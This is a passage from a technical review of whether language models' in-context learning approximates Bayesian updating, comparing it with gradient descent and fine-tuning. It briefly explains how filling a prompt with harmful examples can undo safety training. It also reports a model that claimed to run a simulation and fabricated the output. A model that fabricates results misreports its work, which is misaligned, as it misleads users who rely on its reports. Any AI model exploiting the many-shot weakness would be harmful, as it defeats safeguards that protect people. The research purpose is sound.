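Gupta and colleagues concluded that the errors came mainly from poor priors and not from faulty updating. Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. The coin had a bias of 0.75 for 50 flips and 0.25 for the next 50. To describe the models' forecasts, they used a rule that keeps running counts of heads and tails but multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best fits were all lower:

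| Model | γ without instruction tuning | γ with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 |

After enough flips, this rule moves the forecast a fraction 1 − γ of the way towards each new outcome. The quarter-step rule from the discussion of the martingale property is the case γ = 0.75, and Llama's γ of 0.88 gives a step of about an eighth. On a fair coin, the forecasts of a learner with γ = 0.88 would keep varying around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13, however many flips it received. With a uniform prior and no discounting, the standard deviation would be about 0.05 after 100 flips and would keep shrinking.

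As in the martingale tests, discounting old flips is an error only for a learner that assumes a fixed source, and the coin in this experiment did change. So priors explain all the errors only if "prior" includes the model's expectations about whether the source stays the same.

### Noisy functions

Gaussian processes provide a harder test whose correct answer can be computed exactly. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) drew functions from several Gaussian-process priors, some very smooth and some jagged. They gave Qwen-3 models (8, 14 and 32 billion weights) up to 49 noisy input-output pairs from a function, then asked for the output at a new input. They compared the models' errors with those of a Bayesian predictor that uses the correct prior, and with those of a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the output of the closest input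 seen so far.

The models had much lower error than the nearest-neighbour rule, and their error generally approached that of the Bayesian predictor as they saw more examples. The two larger models beat the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other.

The nearest-neighbour rule is easy to match, however. According to the published settings, the noise and the functions both had a variance of 0.001. Copying a neighbour's output also copies its noise, so the rule has a mean squared error of at least 0.002. A model could match that by always answering zero, the mean of the prior. The models' closeness to the Bayesian predictor is more informative, but it covers a narrow range, because even perfect knowledge of the function would only reduce the error to 0.001. On rapidly varying functions, the models beat the Bayesian predictor after a few examples. No predictor can do that on average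 when the prior is right, so the result must be due to chance or an imperfect reference.

Akata and colleagues also looked for the models' prior by calculating how probable the models' answers were under different Gaussian processes. For functions of one input, the most jagged prior fitted best. But a jagged prior leads to broad forecasts, which make many answers fairly probable. The same calculation also favored it for the predictions of an exact learner with a smooth prior. After a correction for this, smoother priors sometimes fitted better, though the models' priors still seemed to favor functions that vary over short distances.

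### Every short program

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, used a much broader hypothesis space than coins or Gaussian processes, made up of every short program for a simple computer. The computer's five instructions move along a tape of zeros and ones, flip them, and repeat steps in a loop. Of the about 1.5 billion strings of up to 13 instructions, 86 million are valid programs. The prior gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs are more probable.

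In the induction tasks, a model receives up to eight input-output pairs from a hidden program and predicts the program's output for a new input. The exact posterior comes from discarding every program that contradicts the examples and adding up the weights of the rest. In the continuation tasks, the model predicts a program's output one symbol at a time, where each symbol is 0, 1 or "end".

The researchers made 105 runs on models with up to 675 billion weights, including several compressed versions of some models. The table gives results for the induction tasks.

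| Measure | Exact Bayesian predictor | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after eight examples | 100% | 62% on average, 92% at best |
| Probability given to the right answer after eight examples | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| Correct answers lost as examples were added | 1 for every 9 gained | 1 for every 2 gained |

The models' probabilities were available in 81 runs. In 78 of these, the models' forecasts across both types of task were further from the exact posterior than a forecast that always gives each of the three symbols a probability of one third. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their forecasts were no closer to the posterior.

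This comparison is too harsh on the models. Ozelim and Zenil did not tell them which computer or prior they had used, so a model could update perfectly from a different prior and still score badly. They had also selected the tasks for variety in length and difficulty, which made the exact posterior a poor guide to them. On the continuation tasks, the posterior lost 2.65 bits per symbol, against 1.59 for the equal-probability predictor, and 39 of the 80 runs with usable scores predicted the symbols better than the posterior did. Most of the distance between the models and the posterior came from predicting when the output would end, which the selection distorted most. Even when only the choice between 0 and 1 is counted, 69 of the 80 runs were further from the posterior than the equal-probability predictor was.

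Two results depend less on the choice of prior. The examples contain no noise, so each one can only eliminate programs. A Bayesian may abandon a right answer while a wrong program still fits the examples, but once all the surviving programs agree on the new input, its answer cannot change. The exact predictor lost 46 correct answers, all at the first or second example, and recovered every one. The language models ended up wrong on 24% of the tasks they had solved at some point. This does not rule out every prior, because a Bayesian with enough strange programs in its hypothesis space could keep changing its answer for eight examples. Copying is a simpler explanation, since 41% of the wrong answers in the runs through commercial services repeated the output of an earlier example.

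The other result uses Ortega and colleagues' bound on how much a Bayesian loses by not knowing the source. A predictor that knows the program loses nothing here, so the bound covers the Bayesian's whole loss. The models lost more than 20 bits on 39% of the continuation sequences, which a Bayesian could do only if its prior probability for the right program were below one in a million. A predictor that treated the three symbols as equally likely would have lost at most 14.3 bits, even on the longest outputs. Much of the models' loss here also came from the ending, and they lost more than 20 bits on the zeros and ones alone in only 8% of sequences.

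Further training after pretraining seems to make models less stable. The base version of Ministral 3 14B lost 9 correct answers over the 120 induction tasks, the instruction-tuned version lost 39, and the version trained for reasoning lost 54.

### What a learning curve can show

Another approach is to derive the shape that a Bayesian's learning curve should have and see whether it fits. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did this for the probability that a model gives to the correct answer after n examples. With one right task and one group of alternatives, their law is

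`p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]`

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the priors on the right task and on the alternatives, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of a correct example under each. K measures efficiency as the number of Bayesian updates that one example is equivalent to.

Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.01 and gives correct examples a probability of 0.8, while the alternatives give them 0.2, and K is 1. The law predicts that the probability of a correct next example is 0.21 with no examples, 0.28 after two, 0.63 after four and 0.79 after six. Each example multiplies the odds on the right task by four. Cutting the prior to one in 10,000 would therefore delay the rise by a little over three examples, but the curve would still level off at 0.8.

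Arora and colleagues compared the law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. They did this on small transformers trained on GINC, the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues, and on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion weights. The table gives the typical error of each curve as a fraction of the average probability.

| Curve | GINC, fitted to all the data | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Large models |
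|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

On GINC, the Bayesian law best predicted the rest of the curve from its beginning, and the priors it recovered were roughly equal, as they should have been. On the large models, the logistic curve did slightly better, but most differences between curves were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore did not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

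The law's terms can still be useful. For Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior on harmful behaviour, but enough harmful examples in the prompt still raised the posterior to its maximum. This would explain why filling a long prompt with such examples can undo safety training.

A good fit would be weak evidence of a Bayesian mechanism even if the rival curves had fit worse, because the law's priors and probabilities are fitted to the data and the curve is an average over many prompts. Suppose a model never weighs two tasks against each other, but jumps from the wrong task to the right one after a number of examples that varies between prompts. Its average curve would also be S-shaped, and with a suitable spread of jumps it would match the Bayesian law exactly. Researchers could distinguish the two mechanisms by looking at single prompts, or by changing the prior in training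 and checking whether the curve shifts by the predicted amount.

### Working out the posterior in writing

So far, the question has been whether a model's forecasts reflect the evidence when it answers directly. Each forecast comes from a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. A reasoning model can instead write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps become part of its context, so later forward passes can use them, and the model can apply Bayes' rule explicitly.

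Filbry and colleagues compared the two, first checking whether the probabilities that models state are consistent with each other. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1, a guaranteed loss known as a Dutch book. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, they could construct Dutch books in over half of the cases for almost every model and type of test. Within a single chat, they could do so in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

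In the main test, ProteinWorld, a model must identify one of eight invented proteins from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the formulas that link proteins to results, and the results so far. The proteins and formulas are new in every world, so a model cannot have memorised them.

In a small example, Gemma 4 31B had to infer which of four proteins produced a measurement of −1.47. Measurements of Xylocorein have a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, and those of Nebulase have a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.81. The other two proteins almost never produce such a value. With equal priors, the exact posterior is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Without reasoning, the model answered 0.643 and 0.357, which ranked the two proteins correctly but gave Nebulase far too much probability. With reasoning, it calculated the density of the measurement under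 each protein, applied Bayes' rule and got the exact answer.

The full experiments showed the same pattern. Without reasoning, all five open models tested were far from the Bayesian answer after only a few experiments, and their final probability on the true protein was at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian choosing its own experiments. With reasoning, the three newer models stayed close to the exact posterior throughout. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips or answers cut off before the calculation was finished. These models also tended to recheck correct answers for thousands of tokens.

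Filbry and colleagues also used the game of 20 Questions, in which the model guesses an animal. The game has no external correct posterior, so they combined the model's own probabilities for each reply and compared the result with the posterior it stated. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the posterior has no exact formula and has to be estimated by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers in an example with two results.

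| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, Gemini identified the need for a simulation, described running one and made up the output. When the prompt forbade simulation, it used rough approximations that wrongly gave two proteins a probability of zero, which no later evidence can change. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein. The remaining differences from the reference are small enough to be sampling noise.

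These successes don't show that in-context learning itself approximates Bayesian updating, because the prompt supplied the hypotheses, the prior and the formulas, and the models had learned Bayes' rule in training. The remaining task was mostly calculation, so the failures without reasoning also don't show that ordinary next-token forecasts are far from Bayesian. To state a posterior outright, a model must evaluate several Gaussian densities with almost no room to write out the steps, which is quite different from adjusting a forecast after a run of heads.

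This means that a model of Dearnaley's type (a) or (b) could still update well on problems it can write down. But to learn an unfamiliar language from a long prompt, the model has to rely much more on what its forward passes can extract from the context, because nobody can list the possible grammars and calculate the probability of the text under each.

### Training models to update better

Fine-tuning can change how a model learns from its prompt. Akata and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on smooth functions, and its errors on new smooth functions moved closer to the Bayesian predictor's. The training may have changed only the model's prior. Training on correct answers made the model's predictions on jagged functions fit the candidate priors less well, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate predictions, improved the fit on both smooth and jagged functions.

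In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate an ideal Bayesian learner in a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model is given three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and is then told which the user preferred. The user's tastes stay the same, so a good assistant should infer them from the earlier choices. The researchers trained one version on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant and another on the flights the user actually preferred.

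Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The Gemma 2 9B model trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and when it disagreed, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice. The model trained on the user's choices agreed with the assistant 69% of the time. The original model's agreement rate was close to the one third expected from guessing.

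Training on the user's choices did worse than training on the Bayesian's recommendations. In the early rounds, the user's choices are a noisy signal because they depend on tastes that the model cannot yet know. The Bayesian's recommendations depend only on the evidence so far, so a model can probably learn from them with fewer examples. In theory, the user's choices should be enough, since a model that matched their frequencies would have learned the posterior predictive. The measure also favours the Bayesian-trained model, because it counts agreement with the Bayesian.

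To test whether the models had learned more than how to guess well, Tsvilodub and colleagues searched the models' activations for the Bayesian assistant's beliefs about the user. Linear probes recovered these beliefs from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately in the Bayesian-trained one. Inserting a different prior into that model's activations partly changed its recommendations, so it uses such beliefs to some extent.

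The researchers then fed each model's decoded beliefs into the exact rule for choosing a flight. For the Bayesian-trained model, the rule's choices were about as good as the model's own recommendations, which suggests that its remaining errors come from inaccurate beliefs rather than from how it acts on them. The other model's beliefs contained information that its recommendations did not use. Transplanting the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into the other model improved its recommendations, but not to the Bayesian-trained model's level.

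## Whether in-context learning is gradient descent inside the model

Comparing a model's predictions with the exact Bayesian answer shows how good they are, but not how a network with fixed weights arrives at them. One proposal is that the attention layers carry out gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. They would adjust the weights of a much smaller model that exists only in the activations, such as a straight line fitted to the examples, and leave the network's own weights unchanged.

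Dearnaley's two conjectures treat in-context learning and gradient descent as separate processes that each approximate Bayesian learning. If the proposal discussed in this section is right, in-context learning is itself a kind of gradient descent, though on a different model and loss from those in training.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains N examples, each with an input xᵢ, which is a list of numbers, and a target yᵢ. A linear model predicts the target as w·x. Its squared-error loss on the examples is

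`L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²`

and the gradient of this loss is (1/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from w, where η is the learning rate. If w starts at zero, the first step gives

`w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ`

so the prediction for a new input x is

`w·x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)`

This is a sum of the targets, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new input, measured by their dot product.

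Attention also computes a weighted sum, with weights produced by the softmax, which is an exponential followed by rescaling. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so its output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). This matches the gradient descent formula if each example's key is its input, its value is its target multiplied by η/N, and the query is the new input. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave weights that make a linear attention layer do this, provided each token contains both an input and its target.

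A model with more layers can take more gradient descent steps. Without storing w, each layer can subtract from every target the part that the latest step predicts, and the next layer then repeats the calculation on what remains.

### How the gradient step relates to Bayes

Suppose w has two entries, each with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1. The noise in the targets also has variance 1, and η/N is ½. The first example has input (1, 0) and target 2, and the second has input (0, 1) and target −1. The new input (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with each example input, so the prediction after one gradient step is ½ × (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 0.5.

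The exact Bayesian prediction comes from ridge regression, ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, as in the experiments on task diversity. Here XᵀX is the identity matrix, so the formula halves (2, −1) to give a posterior mean for w of (1, −0.5). The prediction is again 0.5.

If the second input changes to (1, 1) and its target stays at −1, the dot products with the new input are 1 and 2, so one gradient step predicts ½ × (2 × 1 − 1 × 2) = 0. The posterior mean of w is (0.6, −0.8), which predicts −0.2. The predictions differ because the two example inputs now overlap, with a 1 in the first position of both. The matrix inverse in ridge regression corrects for this overlap, but a single gradient step does not.

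| Second input | Posterior mean | One step | Two steps | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |

More steps don't produce the Bayesian answer either, because this loss has no term for the prior. They converge to the least-squares solution, which fits both noisy examples exactly. Adding a suitable penalty on large weights, which represents the prior, makes repeated steps converge to the posterior mean in both cases.

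Bayes' rule defines a target, and gradient descent is a procedure that may or may not reach it. For this kind of regression, *From Approximation to Emergence* describes gradient descent as an iterative approximation to the posterior mean. Both accounts can be true of the same network, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

The procedure affects the size of the shortfall. With the second input at (1, 1), a Bayesian learner expects a squared error of 1.6 on the new target, and predicting 0 instead of −0.2 adds 0.04. In Dearnaley's terms, this is a small case of (b), a worse approximation. The extra error comes from taking too few steps, or the wrong kind of step, not from a shortage of memory. The gradient step also produces only a point prediction, so it doesn't explain how a network could estimate the expected error of 1.6.

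### What small transformers compute

This line of research began with Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained a 12-layer transformer on random linear functions of 20 numbers, without noise. On new functions, its squared error (divided by 20) was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, has no error with 20 or more examples. The network could not have got these results by recalling functions from training, because even the best match among the 32 million it was trained on would have given an error of about 0.2.

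Garg and colleagues also tried some simpler methods, one of which estimates w by averaging yᵢxᵢ over the examples. This average is a single gradient step from zero with η = 1. It did far worse than the transformer, so the transformer was doing more than one such step.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved that transformers can implement both gradient descent and ridge regression, then compared trained networks with each. On noiseless functions of eight numbers, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. When the researchers added noise, a large network matched ridge regression with the penalty that Bayes' rule requires, at every noise level and prior variance they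 tried.

These results support the Bayesian account of what the model computes more than any particular account of how it does so. Probes of the activations recovered Σ yᵢxᵢ at around the seventh layer and the least-squares weights at around the twelfth, but this didn't show which procedure the model follows, because gradient descent and ridge regression both use that sum.

Von Oswald and colleagues had more direct evidence because they compared weights as well as predictions. They trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression problems with ten examples each. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched weights they had constructed by hand. Averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged, and both versions got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

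Networks with two and five linear attention layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient descent steps. They behaved instead like a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs in each layer to even out how much they vary in different directions. Networks with softmax attention still resembled gradient descent, but less closely. When inputs and targets came in separate tokens, a two-layer network performed only as well as one gradient step, apparently because it used its first layer to join each target to its input.

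**Faster than gradient descent.** In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues looked at how quickly predictions improve from layer to layer in standard softmax transformers. They trained a separate readout for each layer, so that every layer had its own prediction, and compared these predictions with successive steps of known algorithms. The best match was Iterative Newton, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX by repeating

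`M ← 2M − MSM`

For a single number, each repetition squares the relative error, so an estimate that is 10% off becomes 1% off and then 0.01% off. Gradient descent with a fixed step size only multiplies the error by a constant factor each time.

Each middle layer made about as much progress as three iterations of Newton's method, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformers also performed well when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, which greatly slows gradient descent. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform one iteration of Newton's method per layer, with a few extra layers for preparation. The trained networks progressed about three times as fast, so they were presumably not using that construction.

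The term "gradient descent" is broad enough to make this result less clear. Fu and colleagues note that a later variant of gradient descent reaches the same speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. Still, the evidence from deep networks fits an iterative method that corrects for overlap between inputs better than it fits the plain steps of the original derivation. Such a method also gets closer to the Bayesian answer in the same number of layers.

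**Softmax attention.** The derivation works for linear attention, but most language models use softmax. Theoretical work suggests that the difference matters less in long prompts. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, the output of a single softmax head points in the same direction as one gradient step on the average loss as the context grows. For Gaussian inputs, this happens because softmax gives exponentially more weight to examples that resemble the new input. This shifts the weighted average of the inputs towards the new input, and the average target shifts in proportion.

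*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) also finds that, in the limit of infinitely long prompts, training a softmax layer on linear regression leads to the lowest possible error, the one a Bayesian predictor would have. Neither result gives much information about a prompt with five examples, where the exponential can put most of the weight on one of them.

### Language models trained on text

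Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a much stronger claim, that ordinary pretrained language models learn from examples by "implicit finetuning". They dropped the softmax from the attention formula and separated the tokens of the examples from those of the question:

`output ≈ (W₀ + ΔW)q, where ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ`

W₀ comes from the question's tokens, and the sum runs over the examples' tokens. Gradient descent also changes a linear layer's weights by a sum of products, each between an error signal and an input. Dai and colleagues concluded that the values act as gradients.

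The algebra alone does not support that conclusion, because any set of keys and values produces a ΔW of this form. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values are errors, calculated as the targets minus the current predictions. Whether a language model's values are similar is an empirical question.

Dai and colleagues tested this idea on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, using up to 32 examples from each of six classification datasets. They also fine-tuned the models on the same examples. In-context learning got 86% of the questions that the smaller model answered correctly only after fine-tuning, and 89% for the larger model. On the film-review dataset SST2, the smaller model's overlap was 92%, but in-context learning got 93% of all the questions right, so an overlap of that size would be expected even if the two methods had nothing in common.

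They also compared how the two methods changed the output of the attention layers, using a similarity score that is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average scores were 0.19 and 0.23, against almost exactly 0 for random changes. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found that this score rescaled the outputs before comparing them, so two unrelated random changes could score 0.25 if they were large enough. Without the rescaling, the 1.3-billion-weight model averaged about 0.09 over five datasets, and so did a version with random weights, which cannot learn in context.

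Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that during in-context learning, a layer can use only the output of earlier layers. In ordinary gradient descent, the change to a layer's weights also depends on later layers, because the error signal travels backwards through the network. A modified procedure that trains each layer on its own prediction raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

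*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguished two claims that earlier work had tended to conflate: that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given kind of task, and that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues had shown the first for regression, partly by training networks only on regression tasks.

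Against the second claim, Shen and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence:

- **The weights look wrong.** In the hand-built construction, over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.
- **The number of examples is built in.** The construction multiplies by η/N, and nobody has explained how a pretrained model would adjust this factor as the number of examples changes.
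- **Order matters too much.** Gradient descent on a whole set of examples ignores their order. LLaMA-7B's predictions changed with the order of eight examples, and by more than they did after fine-tuning on one example at a time.
- **The outputs differ.** The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples from four datasets and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those from in-context learning. The lists had less in common than two lists from in-context learning with the examples in different orders.

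The argument from zeros is weak because many matrices without zeros would perform the same calculation, and von Oswald and colleagues had already said that their construction was not unique. A low overlap in outputs also cannot rule out every form of gradient descent, since the outputs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates overlapped little with each other too. Fine-tuning LLaMA itself does not test for a small model hidden in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate such a model by training only one layer's value matrix, but they could not search all the possibilities.

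The order effects are better evidence, though they count equally against exact Bayesian updating for a fixed source, as the exchangeability tests showed. Together, the order effects and the results from untrained networks leave little support for Dai and colleagues' version of the claim. The weaker possibility, that language models run some iterative fitting procedure on suitable prompts, remains open.

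More recent work has extended the analogy without settling that question. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) considers prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. It shows that attention can combine these in the same way as a reinforcement-learning method that favours highly rewarded actions, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

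### Context as a change to the next layer's weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a link between context and weights that needs neither linear attention nor regression. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a feed-forward layer, which processes every token separately and begins by multiplying by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output for some token without the examples in the prompt, and a_C the output with them. Removing the examples and changing W by

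`ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / |a|²`

leaves the result exactly the same, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa_C. The change has rank one, meaning that every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same list of numbers, a. Of all the changes to W that produce this match, it is the smallest.

For example, suppose a is (1, 0), a_C is (1, 2), and W has the single row (3, 1). The layer computes 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 with the examples and 3 without them. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), so the new row is (5, 1), and multiplying it by (1, 0) also gives 5.

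A complete transformer needs a similar change in every layer, plus a correction for the connections that carry activations past each layer. In a ten-layer network trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues found the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to networks that rescale the activations before each layer and to any position in the sequence.

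Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, adapted it to the designs of current models such as Gemma and Llama. In one test, they prompted Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. When they removed the prompt and changed the weights to compensate, the model produced almost exactly the same probabilities.

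The identity therefore holds in real language models, even with softmax. It gives an exact meaning to the idea that a prompt "reprograms" a network, but it doesn't show that the network learns by gradient descent, or that it learns at all. The formula works for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it can't explain why trained models make good use of examples and untrained ones don't.

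The model never computes these changes, either. Goldwaser and colleagues had to run Gemma with the full prompt first to find them, and had to repeat this for every new token. They note that infinitely many other changes would have produced the same output. In the small example, a token with a = (0, 1) would get 1 from both the old row and the new one, so the new row gives it no information from the prompt.

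Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes as gradient descent, with each token of context adding one step. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra, since any sequence of changes can be written as gradient steps on losses chosen to fit. For example, moving a weight from 3 to 5 is a step with learning rate 1 on the loss −2w. The description is informative only if the losses measure performance on the task. Dherin and colleagues prove that they do for linear attention with suitable weights, which recovers von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

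For softmax attention, their evidence is experimental. In transformers trained on regression, the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual fine-tuning on the same examples. Deutch and colleagues' results suggest that such a similarity should be compared with the similarity found in an untrained network before drawing strong conclusions from it.

The identity puts no bound on how much a model can learn from its prompt, even though each change to the weights is small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank-one change to it depends on only about 8,200 numbers. But each change applies to a single token in a single layer, and the next token gets a different one that again depends on the whole context.

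A bound could appear if one fixed change had to serve every token. Dherin and colleagues tried using a single change in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. They fitted it to the separate changes for up to 100 inputs, and with enough inputs it came close to the original network's accuracy on new ones. Regression is an especially favourable case because everything useful in the examples can be summarised in a short, fixed list of numbers, which is harder to do for a long document in an unfamiliar language.

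## Learning from context and learning by fine-tuning compared

A developer with new data for a language model can put the data in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Comparing the two methods on the same data shows which teaches the model more, regardless of the procedure its layers carry out. In Dearnaley's possibility (b), in-context learning approximates Bayesian learning significantly worse than gradient descent does. Testing this possibility also requires knowing how closely gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning.

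### Gradient descent as a posterior sampler

Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of the training data. The batches differ, so the steps are noisy. If the learning rate stays constant, the weights keep moving around the minimum of the loss. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) showed in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that this movement can approximate sampling from a posterior over the weights.

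With a single weight, the argument compares two variances:

`variance of the moving weight = εc / 2aS`

`variance of the posterior = 1 / Na`

Here ε is the learning rate, S the batch size, N the number of training examples, a the curvature of the loss at its minimum, and c the variance of the gradient from one example to the next. The two are equal when ε = 2S/(Nc). Suppose the weight is an estimate of the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, based on 1,000 observations and a flat prior. Then a and c are both 1, and the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.032. With batches of ten, a learning rate of 0.02 gives the weight almost exactly that standard deviation. A rate of 0.2 makes the spread about three times too wide, and a rate that falls to zero leaves no spread.

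The derivation assumes Gaussian noise with constant variance near the minimum, small steps, and a loss shaped like a quadratic bowl. Mandt and colleagues found that the predicted spread closely matched the actual spread in linear regression. They noted that these assumptions often fail early in training, while the weights are still approaching a minimum.

With many weights, a single learning rate gives the exact posterior only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise each step has to be multiplied by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix, which is impractical for a large network. In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) found that the noise in small image classifiers was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of directions. They proved that with such uneven noise, gradient descent samples as if it had a different loss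 from the one it is reducing, and that the weights tend to move in loops instead of wandering at random.

### Counting functions instead of weights

Many different settings of the weights give the same answers, so gradient descent could sample answers well even if it samples weights poorly. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) by training a small network up to a million times, each time from new random weights. The network learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The researchers stopped each run when the network made no errors on the training images, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They treated each possible set of 100 answers as one function.

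The Bayesian probability of a function is the chance that a network with random weights computes it, given that the network classifies every training image correctly. Mingard and colleagues estimated this probability with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, and compared it with the probability that gradient descent finds the function. Of about 10³⁰ possible functions, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.61% for the Bayesian sampler and 1.88% for gradient descent. Other datasets, networks and versions of gradient descent gave broadly similar results.

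These networks were small, with two possible answers per question, and a match within a factor of ten is loose compared with the coin experiments. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". Even gradient descent with extra noise, designed to sample from the posterior, would take unrealistically long to do so.

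In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue for the weaker claim that, late in training and under reasonable settings, gradient descent samples from a tempered posterior restricted to the regions it can reach. Tempering makes evidence count for more or less than it does under Bayes' rule. For example, if evidence counted half as much for the two-bias learner, seeing heads, heads, tails would move its forecast to 0.6 instead of 0.68. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the amount of tempering depends on the learning rate, batch size and dataset size. With vanishingly small steps, gradient descent stops sampling and moves toward a minimum.

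Training produces one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian forecast averages over all possible weights, so a trained network's forecasts would not be Bayesian even if training sampled perfectly from the posterior. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, with both equally likely at first. After heads, heads, tails, a learner that picked one of these values at random from its posterior would forecast 0.8 four times out of five and 0.2 otherwise. Its expected loss would be about 0.20 bits higher than that of the averaged forecast. This extra loss shrinks as data accumulate and the plausible hypotheses make more similar predictions. In-context learning can avoid it entirely, because a single forward pass can output the average.

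### What "less Bayesian" would mean

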